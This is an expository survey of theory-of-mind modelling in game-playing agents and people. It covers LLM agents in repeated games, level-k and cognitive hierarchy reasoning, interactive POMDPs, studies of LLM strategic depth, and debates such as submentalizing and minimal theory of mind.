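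Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds in 30 scenarios across four games. It did better in most scenarios of every game than the other language-model agents they tested, including one with the same planning system but no hypotheses about other players. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, it earned roughly nothing while gathering evidence, and consistently won once it had confirmed a hypothesis.

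Modelling the other player helped most when success depended on understanding that player. In a cooking game, Hypothetical Minds had a clear advantage when its partner shared the work. Simpler agents did relatively well with an idle partner, because they only had to repeat the same steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect, a program trained by reinforcement learning earned the most overall. Cross and colleagues note that a fixed strategy can do well in this game without identifying the opponent's strategy, and that the trained program was probably faster at collecting the resources the game required.

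### When a correct prediction leads to a bad plan

An agent can correctly predict an opponent's next move and still play badly if it ignores how its own actions affect the opponent's later moves. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma. The two players get 6 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

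The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move. If the agent correctly predicts that he will cooperate, it can get 10 points by defecting. But he will defect in the next round, and from then on the agent's best reply to each predicted move is to defect again. Over ten rounds it earns 10 + 9 × 2 = 28 points, whereas it would have earned 60 by cooperating every time.

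Liu, Zhang and Wen found that the Hypothetical Minds method fell into this trap. Cross and colleagues had reported the opposite, that their agent scored highest of all against tit-for-tat because it cooperated more consistently and sometimes forgave a defection. The two teams used different language models and versions of the game, so the trap is probably not inherent to the method.

To avoid this, Liu, Zhang and Wen added two steps. After each round, their agent calculates its regret, the difference between what it earned and the most it could have earned against the opponent's actual move. It then keeps its strategy or, if results are poor, switches to another or gets a new one from the language model. With these additions, the agent returned to stable cooperation with the tit-for-tat player.

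The improvement probably came from the language model, which could infer from earlier rounds that its opponent was copying its moves. The regret formula cannot explain the improvement, because defecting is the best reply to either move in a single round, so the formula assigns regret only to cooperating. It treats the opponent's move as fixed, which is the same mistake that led to the trap.

All the agents in these tests used GPT-4o, and each played every opponent five times. The value of modelling the opponent depended on the game:

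- **Prisoner's dilemma.** GPT-4o without any additions did best against three of the six opponents, and the new agent did best against the other three.
- **Battle of the sexes.** Here two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Modelling the other player helped, and the new agent did best against most opponents.
- **Rock, paper, scissors.** Against an opponent who always made the same move, modelling him was enough, and the extra steps made little difference. They helped against opponents whose moves changed.
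- **Colonel Blotto.** Players divide troops among three battlefields. The new agent's lead grew as the number of possible divisions increased.

Liu, Zhang and Wen designed their agent for opponents who change strategy, but most opponents in the tests followed one fixed rule, even if that rule made their moves vary. The proof that the method eventually finds a best response also assumes that the opponent's strategy stays the same.

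### Simulating what an action does to a mind

Fei and Zhao's system, MENTIS, represents beliefs, goals, emotions and social rules explicitly, and predicts how an action will change them. It needs no training of its own, because it works by giving an existing language model a series of separate tasks. In one of their examples, Alice has hidden a present in the closet, and Bob is looking for it. MENTIS predicts what Alice will do next in six stages:

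1. **Describe the situation.** The present is in the closet and Bob is searching the living room. Alice wants to keep the surprise, and Bob does not know where the present is.
2. **Take Alice's point of view.** MENTIS removes anything that she could not see, know or infer.
3. **Interpret the options.** It separates each possible action into a physical act and its meaning. For example, Alice could point to the kitchen in order to mislead Bob.
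4. **Predict the results.** For each option, it predicts the next physical state and the next mental state. If Alice points to the kitchen, Bob goes there and thinks the present may be there.
5. **Score the results.** It rates whether Alice would choose the action given her beliefs and goals, whether the result is physically possible, and whether the action is socially appropriate.
6. **Choose.** It selects the option with the highest score.

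In the third and fourth stages, MENTIS has to work out how Alice's action would change Bob's belief and what Bob would do as a result. This is similar to Grace's reasoning about Harold.

Fei and Zhao tested it on 448 short stories in text, pictures or video. For each story, the system had to pick a character's most likely next action from six options. The table gives average accuracy scores, out of 100, for eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

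| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Most common answer from six attempts at reasoning | 77.9 |
| Notes on the situation, then an answer | 80.3 |
| Structured description of physical and mental states, then an answer | 82.6 |
| MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 |
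| People | 98.5 |

Removing the mental states lowered MENTIS's score by 12.1 points, which is good evidence that MENTIS uses them. The drop is a less useful measure of what an explicit model of minds adds to a language model, because a language model that reasons freely can also reason about what Alice wants. MENTIS's 10-point gain over six attempts at ordinary reasoning is a better measure. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since MENTIS predicts a physical and a mental result for every option.

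MENTIS helped most on stories about relations between people, which depend more on understanding minds. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 26.4 points higher than direct answers on these stories and 14 points higher on stories about objects and resources. Weaker language models gained more from MENTIS than stronger ones. GPT-4.1 improved by 28 points over its direct answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 21.1.

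The test may favour MENTIS somewhat, because Fei and Zhao built the test and annotated its stories with the same categories that MENTIS uses. In the test, Alice may be planning to change Bob's mind, but MENTIS only has to predict what she will do. The results don't show whether a robot that used MENTIS to choose its own actions would be better at helping people.

To find out where MENTIS goes wrong, Fei and Zhao ran tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in which they replaced its output with the correct answer at one stage at a time. Correcting the description of the starting situation raised the score from 90.7 to 93.5. Correcting the predictions of each action's results instead raised it to 94.2, the largest gain from any single stage. MENTIS was better at working out what people currently believe and want than at predicting how an action would change the situation and the people in it.

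## How many levels of "I think that you think" do agents use?

In Fei and Zhao's example, Alice points to the kitchen so that Bob will not look for the present in the closet. This works if Bob trusts her. If he realises she wants to keep the surprise, he may decide she is misleading him and try the closet. Alice could then point to the closet, expecting him to avoid it, but if he expects that too, she should have pointed to the kitchen. To predict where Bob will look, she needs a model of him that includes his model of her, which may in turn include how he thinks she models him.

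Nobody can follow this regress forever. One solution is to find an equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best choice given what the others actually do. Their beliefs about one another are then correct, so further reasoning changes nothing. But in many experiments, people's beliefs about one another are wrong. The alternative is to stop the regress after a few steps and assume that the last agent in the chain does not think about anyone else.

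The order of a belief is the number of levels of belief it involves. If Bob thinks the present is in the kitchen, his belief is first order. If Alice thinks that Bob thinks so, her belief is second order.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists measure people's depth of reasoning with a game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. It is called the beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would like best.

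In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) classified players by how many steps they reason, an approach now known as level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about the others and might pick any number, so his average guess is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. As k increases, the guesses approach 0, which is the only equilibrium.

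Nagel played the game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of about $13. The average first guess was 36.7. Almost half the guesses were close to those of level 1 or level 2, and no more than 10% were at level 3 or above. Nobody guessed 0. When Nagel changed the multiplier from two thirds to one half, the average fell to 27.1, so people were taking the rules into account.

A person who reasons at a low level may still be able to reason further. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so a level-2 guess of 22.2 was close to winning, while a level-3 player would have guessed too low. The best depth is one level above the other players.

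Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Guesses fell from round to round, but the most common depth was still two steps. Players seemed to start from the previous round's average instead of from 50. If that average was 30, for example, a player reasoning two steps would guess 13.3. Guesses that move towards equilibrium are therefore not in themselves evidence of deeper reasoning.

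### The cognitive hierarchy

It is odd to assume that everyone else is exactly one level below oneself. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead assumed that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The proportion of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

The single number τ is the average level. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. Players know the relative sizes of the groups below them, but they overlook anyone at their own level or higher.

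A level-2 player therefore considers only levels 0 and 1. She rescales their shares from 22% and 33% to 40% and 60%, so that they add up to 100%. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7. The same calculation gives the higher-level guesses.

| Level | Guess in level-k reasoning | Guess in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
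| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, extra levels soon stop making much difference because few players are thought to be at the higher ones. Even a player who could reason through any number of levels would guess about 22. This gives people a reason to stop after a few steps, in addition to the limits of their working memory.

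Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for each of 24 sets of beauty-contest results, and the median was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 fitted the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds, and the researchers suggested using 1.5 for untested games.

The model predicts less accurately when only two people play the beauty contest. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 is the best guess whatever the other person does. Anyone who thinks at least one step ahead should choose it. More people choose 0 than in three-player games, but far fewer than the model predicts. Some shallow play therefore comes from failing to work out the game, not from beliefs about the other players.

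People also reason to different depths in different games. In the money request game, two players each ask for and receive between 11 and 20 shekels, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A level-0 player asks for 20, level 1 for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to published results and found that people averaged just over three steps in this game, but 1.78 in a two-player guessing game.

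### How much does each extra order gain?

In 2013 Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij used simulations to find out when higher orders of theory of mind are worth having. Their simplest agents had zero-order theory of mind. In rock, paper, scissors, such an agent tracks its opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply.

An agent with first-order theory of mind considers what it would do in its opponent's place. If it has often played rock, it expects the opponent to have noticed and to play paper, so it plays scissors. An agent with second-order theory of mind expects its opponent to reason this way. If the opponent has often played rock, the agent thinks the opponent will expect paper and play scissors, so the agent plays rock.

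In four competitive games studied by De Weerd and colleagues, agents with first-order and second-order theory of mind clearly beat opponents that had less. Third-order theory of mind added much less. De Weerd and colleagues count how many times an agent attributes a belief, so their second-order theory of mind involves third-order beliefs in the terms used above. Their agents could also switch to a lower order when it predicted the opponent better, since overestimating an opponent can be as harmful as underestimating it.

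The same researchers later simulated pairs of agents that had to agree on a way of signalling to each other. First-order and second-order theory of mind could help them agree faster, but sometimes the pair cooperated better when they reasoned at lower orders. The value of each extra order thus depends on the task, the other agent and how much computation it takes.

### Interactive POMDPs

Level-k reasoning was designed for games in which everyone chooses at once. An agent that acts over a longer period, and can see only part of what is going on, has to keep updating its model of the other agent. An ordinary POMDP, the planning model used in inverse planning, tracks only the state of the world. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended it to other minds. For an agent *i* dealing with another agent *j*, an interactive POMDP has six parts:

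⟨ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ, Rᵢ⟩, where ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

S is the set of physical states, and Mⱼ is the set of possible models of the other agent. An interactive state combines a physical state with a model, such as "the present is in the closet, and Bob wants to find it and is 70% sure it is in the kitchen". A contains every combination of the two agents' actions, and Tᵢ gives the probability that each combination leads to a given physical state. Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent *i* might make, Oᵢ gives the probability of each observation, and Rᵢ is agent *i*'s reward.

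If Alice used this method, she would begin every step by solving Bob's planning problem under each model of him to predict his next action. She would then work out what he might have seen as a result and how it would change his beliefs. Finally, she would use her own observations to adjust the probability of each interactive state.

Bob's beliefs may include beliefs about Alice, whose beliefs may include beliefs about Bob, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi end this regress at level 0, where an agent treats the other's actions as noise in the environment. A level-1 agent can model the other as a level-0 agent, and a level-2 agent can model the other as a level-1 agent. A robot would need to be at least level 2 to consider what a person expects of it.

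The computation required rises steeply with depth. If an agent considers M models at each level, reasoning at level *l* means solving roughly Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With 10 models at each level, that is 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Even one POMDP can be intractable. The number of models also grows over time. If Bob could have seen any of three things at each step, Alice's single model of him becomes three after one step and 243 after five. Programs that use interactive POMDPs therefore have to keep the levels shallow, limit the number of models, or approximate.

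### Epistemic planning

Epistemic planning usually handles nested beliefs with logic instead of probabilities. The planner starts with a set of possible worlds and a record of which ones each agent considers possible. Bob believes that the present is in the kitchen if it is there in every world he considers possible. Alice believes that Bob believes this if he believes it in every world she considers possible. One set of worlds can therefore represent beliefs of any order.

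An action can change the facts, what the agents consider possible, or both. If Alice moves the present while Bob is out of the room, its location changes but his belief does not. The planner searches for actions that achieve a goal such as "Alice knows that Bob does not know where the present is".

In 2011 Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved that no algorithm can determine, for every planning problem involving several agents' beliefs, whether a plan exists. Practical planners avoid this by restricting the kinds of action they allow or limiting how deeply beliefs can nest.

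### Language models that choose their depth

Recent experiments have given conflicting results on whether large language models adjust their depth of reasoning. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested eight models on the beauty contest, the money request game and a new game consisting only of a table of payoffs. They included the new game because the other two could have appeared in the models' training data.

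When the prompt specified the opponent's level, most models found the best reply even at fairly deep levels. Models trained to reason at length did better than the others. In the beauty contest, many errors were in arithmetic, and accepting answers within 10% of the correct number instead of 5% often raised scores considerably.

When the models could choose their own depth in the beauty contest, six of the eight most often stopped at level 3 or 4. Their depth also depended on the opponent named in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 typically reasoned at level 2 against humans but reached the equilibrium against experts or copies of itself. In 37% of its runs, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking reasoned to a deeper level before returning to the one it used for its final answer. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli conclude that the models limit their depth because they expect some opponents not to reason very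 far.

They found less step-by-step reasoning in the money request game, where the best replies form a cycle. The best reply to 20 is 19 and the best reply to 12 is 11, but the best reply to 11 is 20. Models tended to pick a number that stood out, such as the highest or lowest, or to mention a memorized equilibrium.

### Language models as fixed-level players

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing six sizes of a single model, Qwen 2.5. In the beauty contest, each size mostly gave one or two answers, whereas people's guesses were spread over several levels. Larger models generally guessed lower, with two exceptions. Making the output more random spread a model's guesses around its usual answer but did not produce the mix of levels seen in people.

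The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed about 44.4 at every setting. This is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from the highest possible guess. It does not match any level counted from 50, and a researcher who assumed that everyone starts there would place the model below level 1.

The other game was a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens each round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and then less and less. In the data Teo used, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the largest model almost always contributed as much as before.

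Teo proposes that the models retrieve a level that their training has associated with a type of game and then stick to it. They reacted when the prompt stated what the others would contribute. For each extra token the others would give, the largest model gave about half a token or a little more, much like people. But the models seemed to lack a way to revise their expectations as the game went on.

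### GPT-5 and opponents of different levels

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents, each a separate run of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In an inspection game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that based its choices on what the employee had done and what the employee would expect it to do. GPT-5 and people earned about the same, and second-order reasoning best described the choices of both.

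The other models earned less than people when the prompt asked only for a choice. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds. When the prompt first asked the models to predict the employer's choice, all three earned more, and GPT-4.1 did as well as people. But only GPT-4.1 predicted those choices better than chance. DeepSeek probably earned more because it stopped making the same choice in almost every round, not because it could predict what the employer would do.

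The evidence that GPT-5 adapts its depth of reasoning comes from rock, paper, scissors. GPT-5 and human players faced programs at levels 0, 1 and 2 for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, and its scores rose with the opponent's level, while people's fell slightly. Sohail and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each player's level from its choices. They found that GPT-5 reasoned one level above every opponent, which is the best depth, while people clearly did so only against the level 0 program.

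There are three reasons for caution. Each run of GPT-5 met only one opponent, and the researchers combined three runs into one "participant", so GPT-5 never had to notice a change of opponent. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The estimates of its level left out many rounds because no level was clearly the most likely, and players who more often matched their opponent's level did not score significantly higher. GPT-5's scores are good evidence that it learned to predict its opponents, but weaker evidence that it did so by representing their level of reasoning.

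### Why the results differ

The three studies used different models and gave them different information.

| Study | Models | Games | Information about the opponent | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli | Eight, including o3 and Claude 3.7 | Three games of one round | A level, a type of player or nothing | Depth varies with the opponent |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5 in six sizes | Beauty contest for one round, public goods for ten | Earlier contributions in the public goods game | Depth stays fixed |
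| Sohail and colleagues | GPT-5 and three others | Two games of 40 to 150 rounds | The last ten rounds | GPT-5 adapts, and DeepSeek adapts only to simple opponents |

Teo's models were smaller and older than most of the others, and had no special training in reasoning at length. Teo accepts that larger models may behave differently. Kader and Lee found a similar gap between ordinary models and reasoning models. In the beauty contest, OpenAI's o1 averaged 4.42 steps and GPT-4 averaged 2.39.

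Public goods games are also a poor test of depth. A player who puts in a token gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player should contribute nothing whatever the others do, and every level from 1 up would make the same choice. Whether someone contributes depends more on how cooperative they are than on how deeply they reason. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found that they were similar in strategic depth, while their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

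A game can reveal a player's level only if each level leads to a different choice. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that some standard games don't meet this condition. Suppose two players are dividing a pile of goods, and a level-0 player claims a certain share. A level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player claims what that leaves, which is the same share the level-0 player claimed.

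Zhang and Sarkar designed four games in which the levels can be told apart and tested four recent models against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. The table shows the range of the four models' scores when those moves contained little randomness.

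| Game | Correct when told the opponent's level | Correct when inferring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modified money request game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Two players claiming shares of a sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Money request game for five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

This explains much of the conflict, because models that reason well from a stated level may still fail to infer that level from behaviour. How badly they fail depends on the game. In the auction, most wrong answers were only one level off, but in the sharing game hardly any were close. GPT-5's task in rock, paper, scissors was easier because there were three possible opponents and it got feedback after every round.

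Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores when told the opponent's level, because it often stopped one level short, though it calculated the individual replies correctly. In the modified money request game, it got 81% correct when it had to infer the level, compared with 49% when it was told. Its low score when told the level is therefore not good evidence of a limit on how deeply it can reason.

Familiarity with a game matters too. When Kader and Lee changed the multiplier in the beauty contest from two thirds to four thirds, so that guesses should rise towards 100, o1's average fell from 4.42 steps of reasoning to 0.95. They suggest that its training data mostly described versions in which guesses go down. This supports Teo's idea that models partly retrieve their strategies, even if the strategies are not always fixed.

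Models also appear to adjust during play. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning*, all six models lowered their guesses over ten rounds of the two-thirds game. Like Nagel's participants, they may have used the previous average as a new starting point without reasoning more deeply. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had models play a bluffing game. The gap between the models' bluffing rate and an approximate equilibrium had shrunk by 93% by the tenth round, but the ranking of the models depended on the prompt wording and model version.

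Estimates of depth also depend on the statistical method. For Nagel's two-thirds data, Kader and Lee estimated an average of 0 steps, with an uncertainty range up to 1.09. Camerer and colleagues' median estimate for games of this kind was 1.61. A model might therefore appear to reason more deeply than people in one paper but not in another.

A prompt or program can also make a model reason at more levels than it would by itself. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 predict what each opponent would do at one level, then use those predictions to work out the next level. This raised its estimated depth from 0.25 to 1.89, close to the 1.91 of financial newspaper readers who had played a similar game. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), however, tested 22 models and found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently improve decisions.

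What a model reasons about may matter more. Zhang and Sarkar had models infer an opponent's level and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. DeepSeek v4 Pro did this in 66% of trials and was right in 21% of those, compared with 10% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 6% of trials and was right about twice as often when it did as when it didn't. The researchers did not control when the models reasoned this way, so the models may have done it more often in games where the opponent's level was easier to infer.

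## Can agents do without a model of other minds?

Modelling other minds takes effort, so an agent has reason to avoid it when something simpler works. Adults seem to avoid it surprisingly often, even though most people can pass a false belief task by age five.

### Adults who ignore what a partner can see

*Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) studied this with a communication game. A director and a listener sit on opposite sides of a grid of shelves, and the director tells the listener which objects to move. Suppose the director says "move the tape". Both of them can see a cassette tape, but the listener also knows of a roll of sticky tape in a slot that the director can't see into. The director can't mean the roll, because she doesn't know it is there.

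Even so, 71% of listeners tried to move the hidden object at least once in four such cases, and listeners did so in 30% of cases overall. Nobody tried to move it when it didn't fit the instruction. It made no difference whether listeners had hidden the object themselves, had practised the director's role, or knew that the director had a false belief about what was hidden. Keysar and colleagues conclude that adults have a sophisticated theory of mind but do not reliably use it to interpret what others do.

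In *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, Hawkins and Goodman (2016) object that the director was reading from a script. A real speaker who knew some objects were out of her sight would probably say "the cassette tape", in case one of them was another kind of tape. A listener who expects this may take "tape" alone to mean the roll, the object that best fits the word. On this view, the listener makes the mistake because he is thinking about how speakers choose their words.

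In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) tested the idea with 116 pairs of people online. Listeners chose the hidden object in 51% of cases when the director had to use the original script, and in 20% when she could use her own words. Directors who chose their own words gave descriptions that fitted the right object much better than the hidden one, though they did not know what the hidden one was. Across both groups, errors fell from 43% in the first case to 30% in the fourth, so listeners could adjust when a director was less helpful than they expected.

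These results show that the script inflated the error rate, but they are weaker evidence that listeners were thinking about the director's mind. Errors were rare when the description fitted the right object better from the listener's own point of view, so a listener who never considered what the director could see would also have done well. The director's extra words may have made perspective-taking unnecessary.

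Listeners apparently find it harder to use the other person's perspective than to work it out. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, found that people made no more mistakes when they had to judge how an object looked to the director than when they only had to judge whether she could see it. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, told all their participants that the director could not see into certain slots and could not be asking about the objects there. Half of them also heard one worked example, explaining that if she asked for "the short torch", she must mean the shorter of the torches she could see. The example cut errors from 56% to 5%.

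In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues split the example into two parts. Telling people which torch the director must mean reduced their errors, but telling them not to choose the torch she couldn't see had no significant effect. People who had already got one answer right without the full example still made mistakes afterwards, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

### Scripts and familiar partners

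Outside the laboratory, people can often rely on conventions. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe people as "lazy mindreaders" who follow familiar scripts and start thinking about other minds only when something goes wrong. A customer can order coffee without wondering what the barista believes, because both know how such exchanges go.

However, a script may depend on earlier mindreading. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite research in which partners had to count together. The partners needed a model of each other to arrive at a strategy, but once they had settled on one, they could reuse it without thinking about each other, as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same. Similarly, people who have simulated a new device later just recall what it does.

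### Imitating people by statistics

A program can also use reasoning that people have already done. In the negotiation game Coloured Trails, players trade the coloured chips they need to cross a board. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that a program with no explicit theory of mind, which learned statistical patterns from records of human games, played about as well as an earlier program that reasoned explicitly about its partner's goals and beliefs. The comparison went only as far as second-order theory of mind, because higher orders took too much computation.

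The chess program Maia learned from human games to play like people of a given strength, mistakes included. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts the human player's choice about half the time. It uses the position on the board and keeps no separate record of what the player believes or intends.

Both programs are good evidence that an agent can behave much like a person without an explicit model of a mind. But the people whose games they learned from may have used theory of mind to choose their moves, so the programs could have learned to imitate choices that depended on it. Chess is also an easy case, because both players see the whole board, so neither can have a false belief about where a piece is. And a network with no part labelled "beliefs" might still have learned to represent something like them, a possibility we can't rule out from its play alone.

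### Povinelli's problem

Research on animals has faced the same difficulty for decades. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee takes a banana only if a barrier has hidden it from a dominant chimpanzee. She may reason that the dominant chimpanzee hasn't seen the banana, so doesn't know about it and won't come for it. Or she may follow a rule that dominant chimpanzees don't come for food when a barrier has stood between it and their eyes.

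Daniel Povinelli argued that experiments of this kind cannot separate the two explanations. A chimpanzee cannot observe another's ignorance directly, so even one that reads minds has to infer it from something visible, such as the barrier, and also has to know what an ignorant chimpanzee will do. An animal that knows both could connect the barrier to the behaviour directly, without representing the ignorance. A critic can propose a rule of this kind for any visible sign the experimenters choose.

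One reply is that the number of rules would grow quickly. If there are five signs that another animal has seen some food, and seeing it affects four kinds of behaviour, an animal would need 20 rules to connect each sign to each behaviour. With one intermediate state, "has seen the food", it needs only nine connections, five leading in and four leading out. This makes an intermediate state more plausible as the evidence accumulates, but it does not prove that the animal thinks of it as a state of someone's mind. A better test is whether an animal can use its own experience to interpret a sign whose effect on others' behaviour it has never seen. The apes that had learned that a barrier was see-through did this.

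### Submentalizing

In 2014 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes similarly proposed that some apparent mindreading in people comes from general processes, such as attention and memory, that produce the same results without representing mental states. She called this "submentalizing".

Heyes's main example is the dot task. Participants look at a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one wall, and say how many dots they themselves can see. They answer more slowly if the figure would see a different number. Some psychologists took this to mean that people automatically work out what others can see. Heyes argued that the figure may simply draw attention to one side of the room, and she and her colleagues found that an arrow slowed people down in much the same way.

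*Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* suggests another explanation. In the usual version, participants sometimes answer for the figure instead of themselves, and switching between the two may slow them down. If they only answer for themselves, the figure may have no effect. Other researchers have blocked the figure's view with barriers or opaque goggles. This should remove the effect if it depends on what the figure can see, but their results conflict.

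Submentalizing is a serious alternative explanation when the evidence is small differences in reaction time or in where people look. It is much less plausible when someone can explain that Harold went to the wrong parking lot because nobody had told him the truck had moved. Heyes accepts that people think about minds in cases like this.

### Minimal theory of mind

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly describe a middle position, in which an observer tracks something simpler than another agent's beliefs. In their minimal theory of mind, an agent "encounters" an object when the object is near enough, in view and so on. The agent then "registers" the object at the place where it last encountered it. The observer can predict that the agent will look for the object there, even if the object has since moved.

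This is enough to predict that Harold will walk to the north lot, because he encountered the truck there this morning and so registers it there. The observer doesn't need to understand that beliefs can be true or false, or work out how Harold's beliefs and desires fit together. But registration is more than a rule about visible behaviour, because it is a lasting state of Harold that nobody can see and that can be out of date.

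The drawback of this simplification is that a registration connects a person to an object regardless of how he thinks of it. Suppose someone has repainted the Lebanese truck, and Harold passes it in the south lot without recognising it. An observer with only the minimal theory would conclude that he now registers the truck in the south lot and will buy his lunch there, when in fact he will carry on to the north lot.

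Apperly and Butterfill think that people have a fast system with limits like these and a slower, more flexible one. If so, mistakes about identity should show up in people's quick reactions but not in their considered answers. Some experiments have found this pattern in where people look first. But other measures of this kind have often failed to replicate, so the evidence for two separate systems is not strong.

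### Do people need to infer mental states at all?

Enactivists, who think of the mind as something a creature does in its dealings with the world, have a more radical objection. The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Daniel Hutto argue that theory-theory and simulation theory both wrongly assume that other minds are hidden and people must infer what is in them. In ordinary life, they say, a person can see that a friend is angry or reaching for a glass, and responds without forming a hypothesis about the friend's mental state. Babies react to faces, voices and gestures long before they can pass a false belief task.

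Hutto adds that when people do need to explain someone's action by that person's reasons, they rely on a skill they learned from stories. A child who has heard many stories in which characters act on what they want and believe knows what sort of explanation to look for, without needing a general theory of how minds work.

The usual reply is that an experience can feel direct even if the process behind it involves inference. People simply see that a table is solid and some distance away, though their brains have to work this out from flat images on the retina. Recognising anger could likewise depend on a model of minds. Enactivists answer that such processing is part of perception, and that describing it as reasoning about mental states is misleading. The disagreement is then partly about what should count as a model.

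False beliefs are harder for the enactivists to explain. Harold walks to the north lot the same way whether the truck is there or he only thinks it is, so to know that he is mistaken, Grace has to combine what she sees now with what he saw this morning. Gallagher and Hutto accept that people sometimes have to work out what others think, but they regard this as a special skill for puzzling cases. That claim fits the results of Keysar and colleagues rather well.

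### What happens when the partner changes

The alternatives so far work best when little changes. A rule that predicts Harold's behaviour may not help Grace when she has a new goal, such as getting him to the truck without telling Luke where it is. The rule may also fail when she meets someone new.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program would learn to model its partners if nothing in its design required it to. They trained small neural networks with memory to play a cooking game. The networks earned rewards for delivering soups and, early in training, for steps in making them, but never for modelling a partner. Each network's partner might be quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, or the reverse, and the network could decide which job the partner did.

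The networks did well with new partners, and better than networks without a memory and networks trained with only one partner. To find out whether the networks stored anything about a partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a simple program to read the partner's speed at each job from the network's memory. The program did no better than chance at the start of a game, and became more accurate as the network gained experience with the partner.

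In another test, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths. The network soon gave the new partner the other job, and soup production recovered. Networks that had trained with many partners but could not choose their jobs stored much less information about their partners, less even than networks that had trained with just one. Being able to use the information seems to have mattered more than training with many partners.

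This is good evidence that an agent can come to model a partner without a special module for it. But the networks modelled how fast their partners worked, and the game did not require them to represent what a partner believed or wanted.

### A proof that general agents need world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices alone. This is true no matter how the agent was built or trained.

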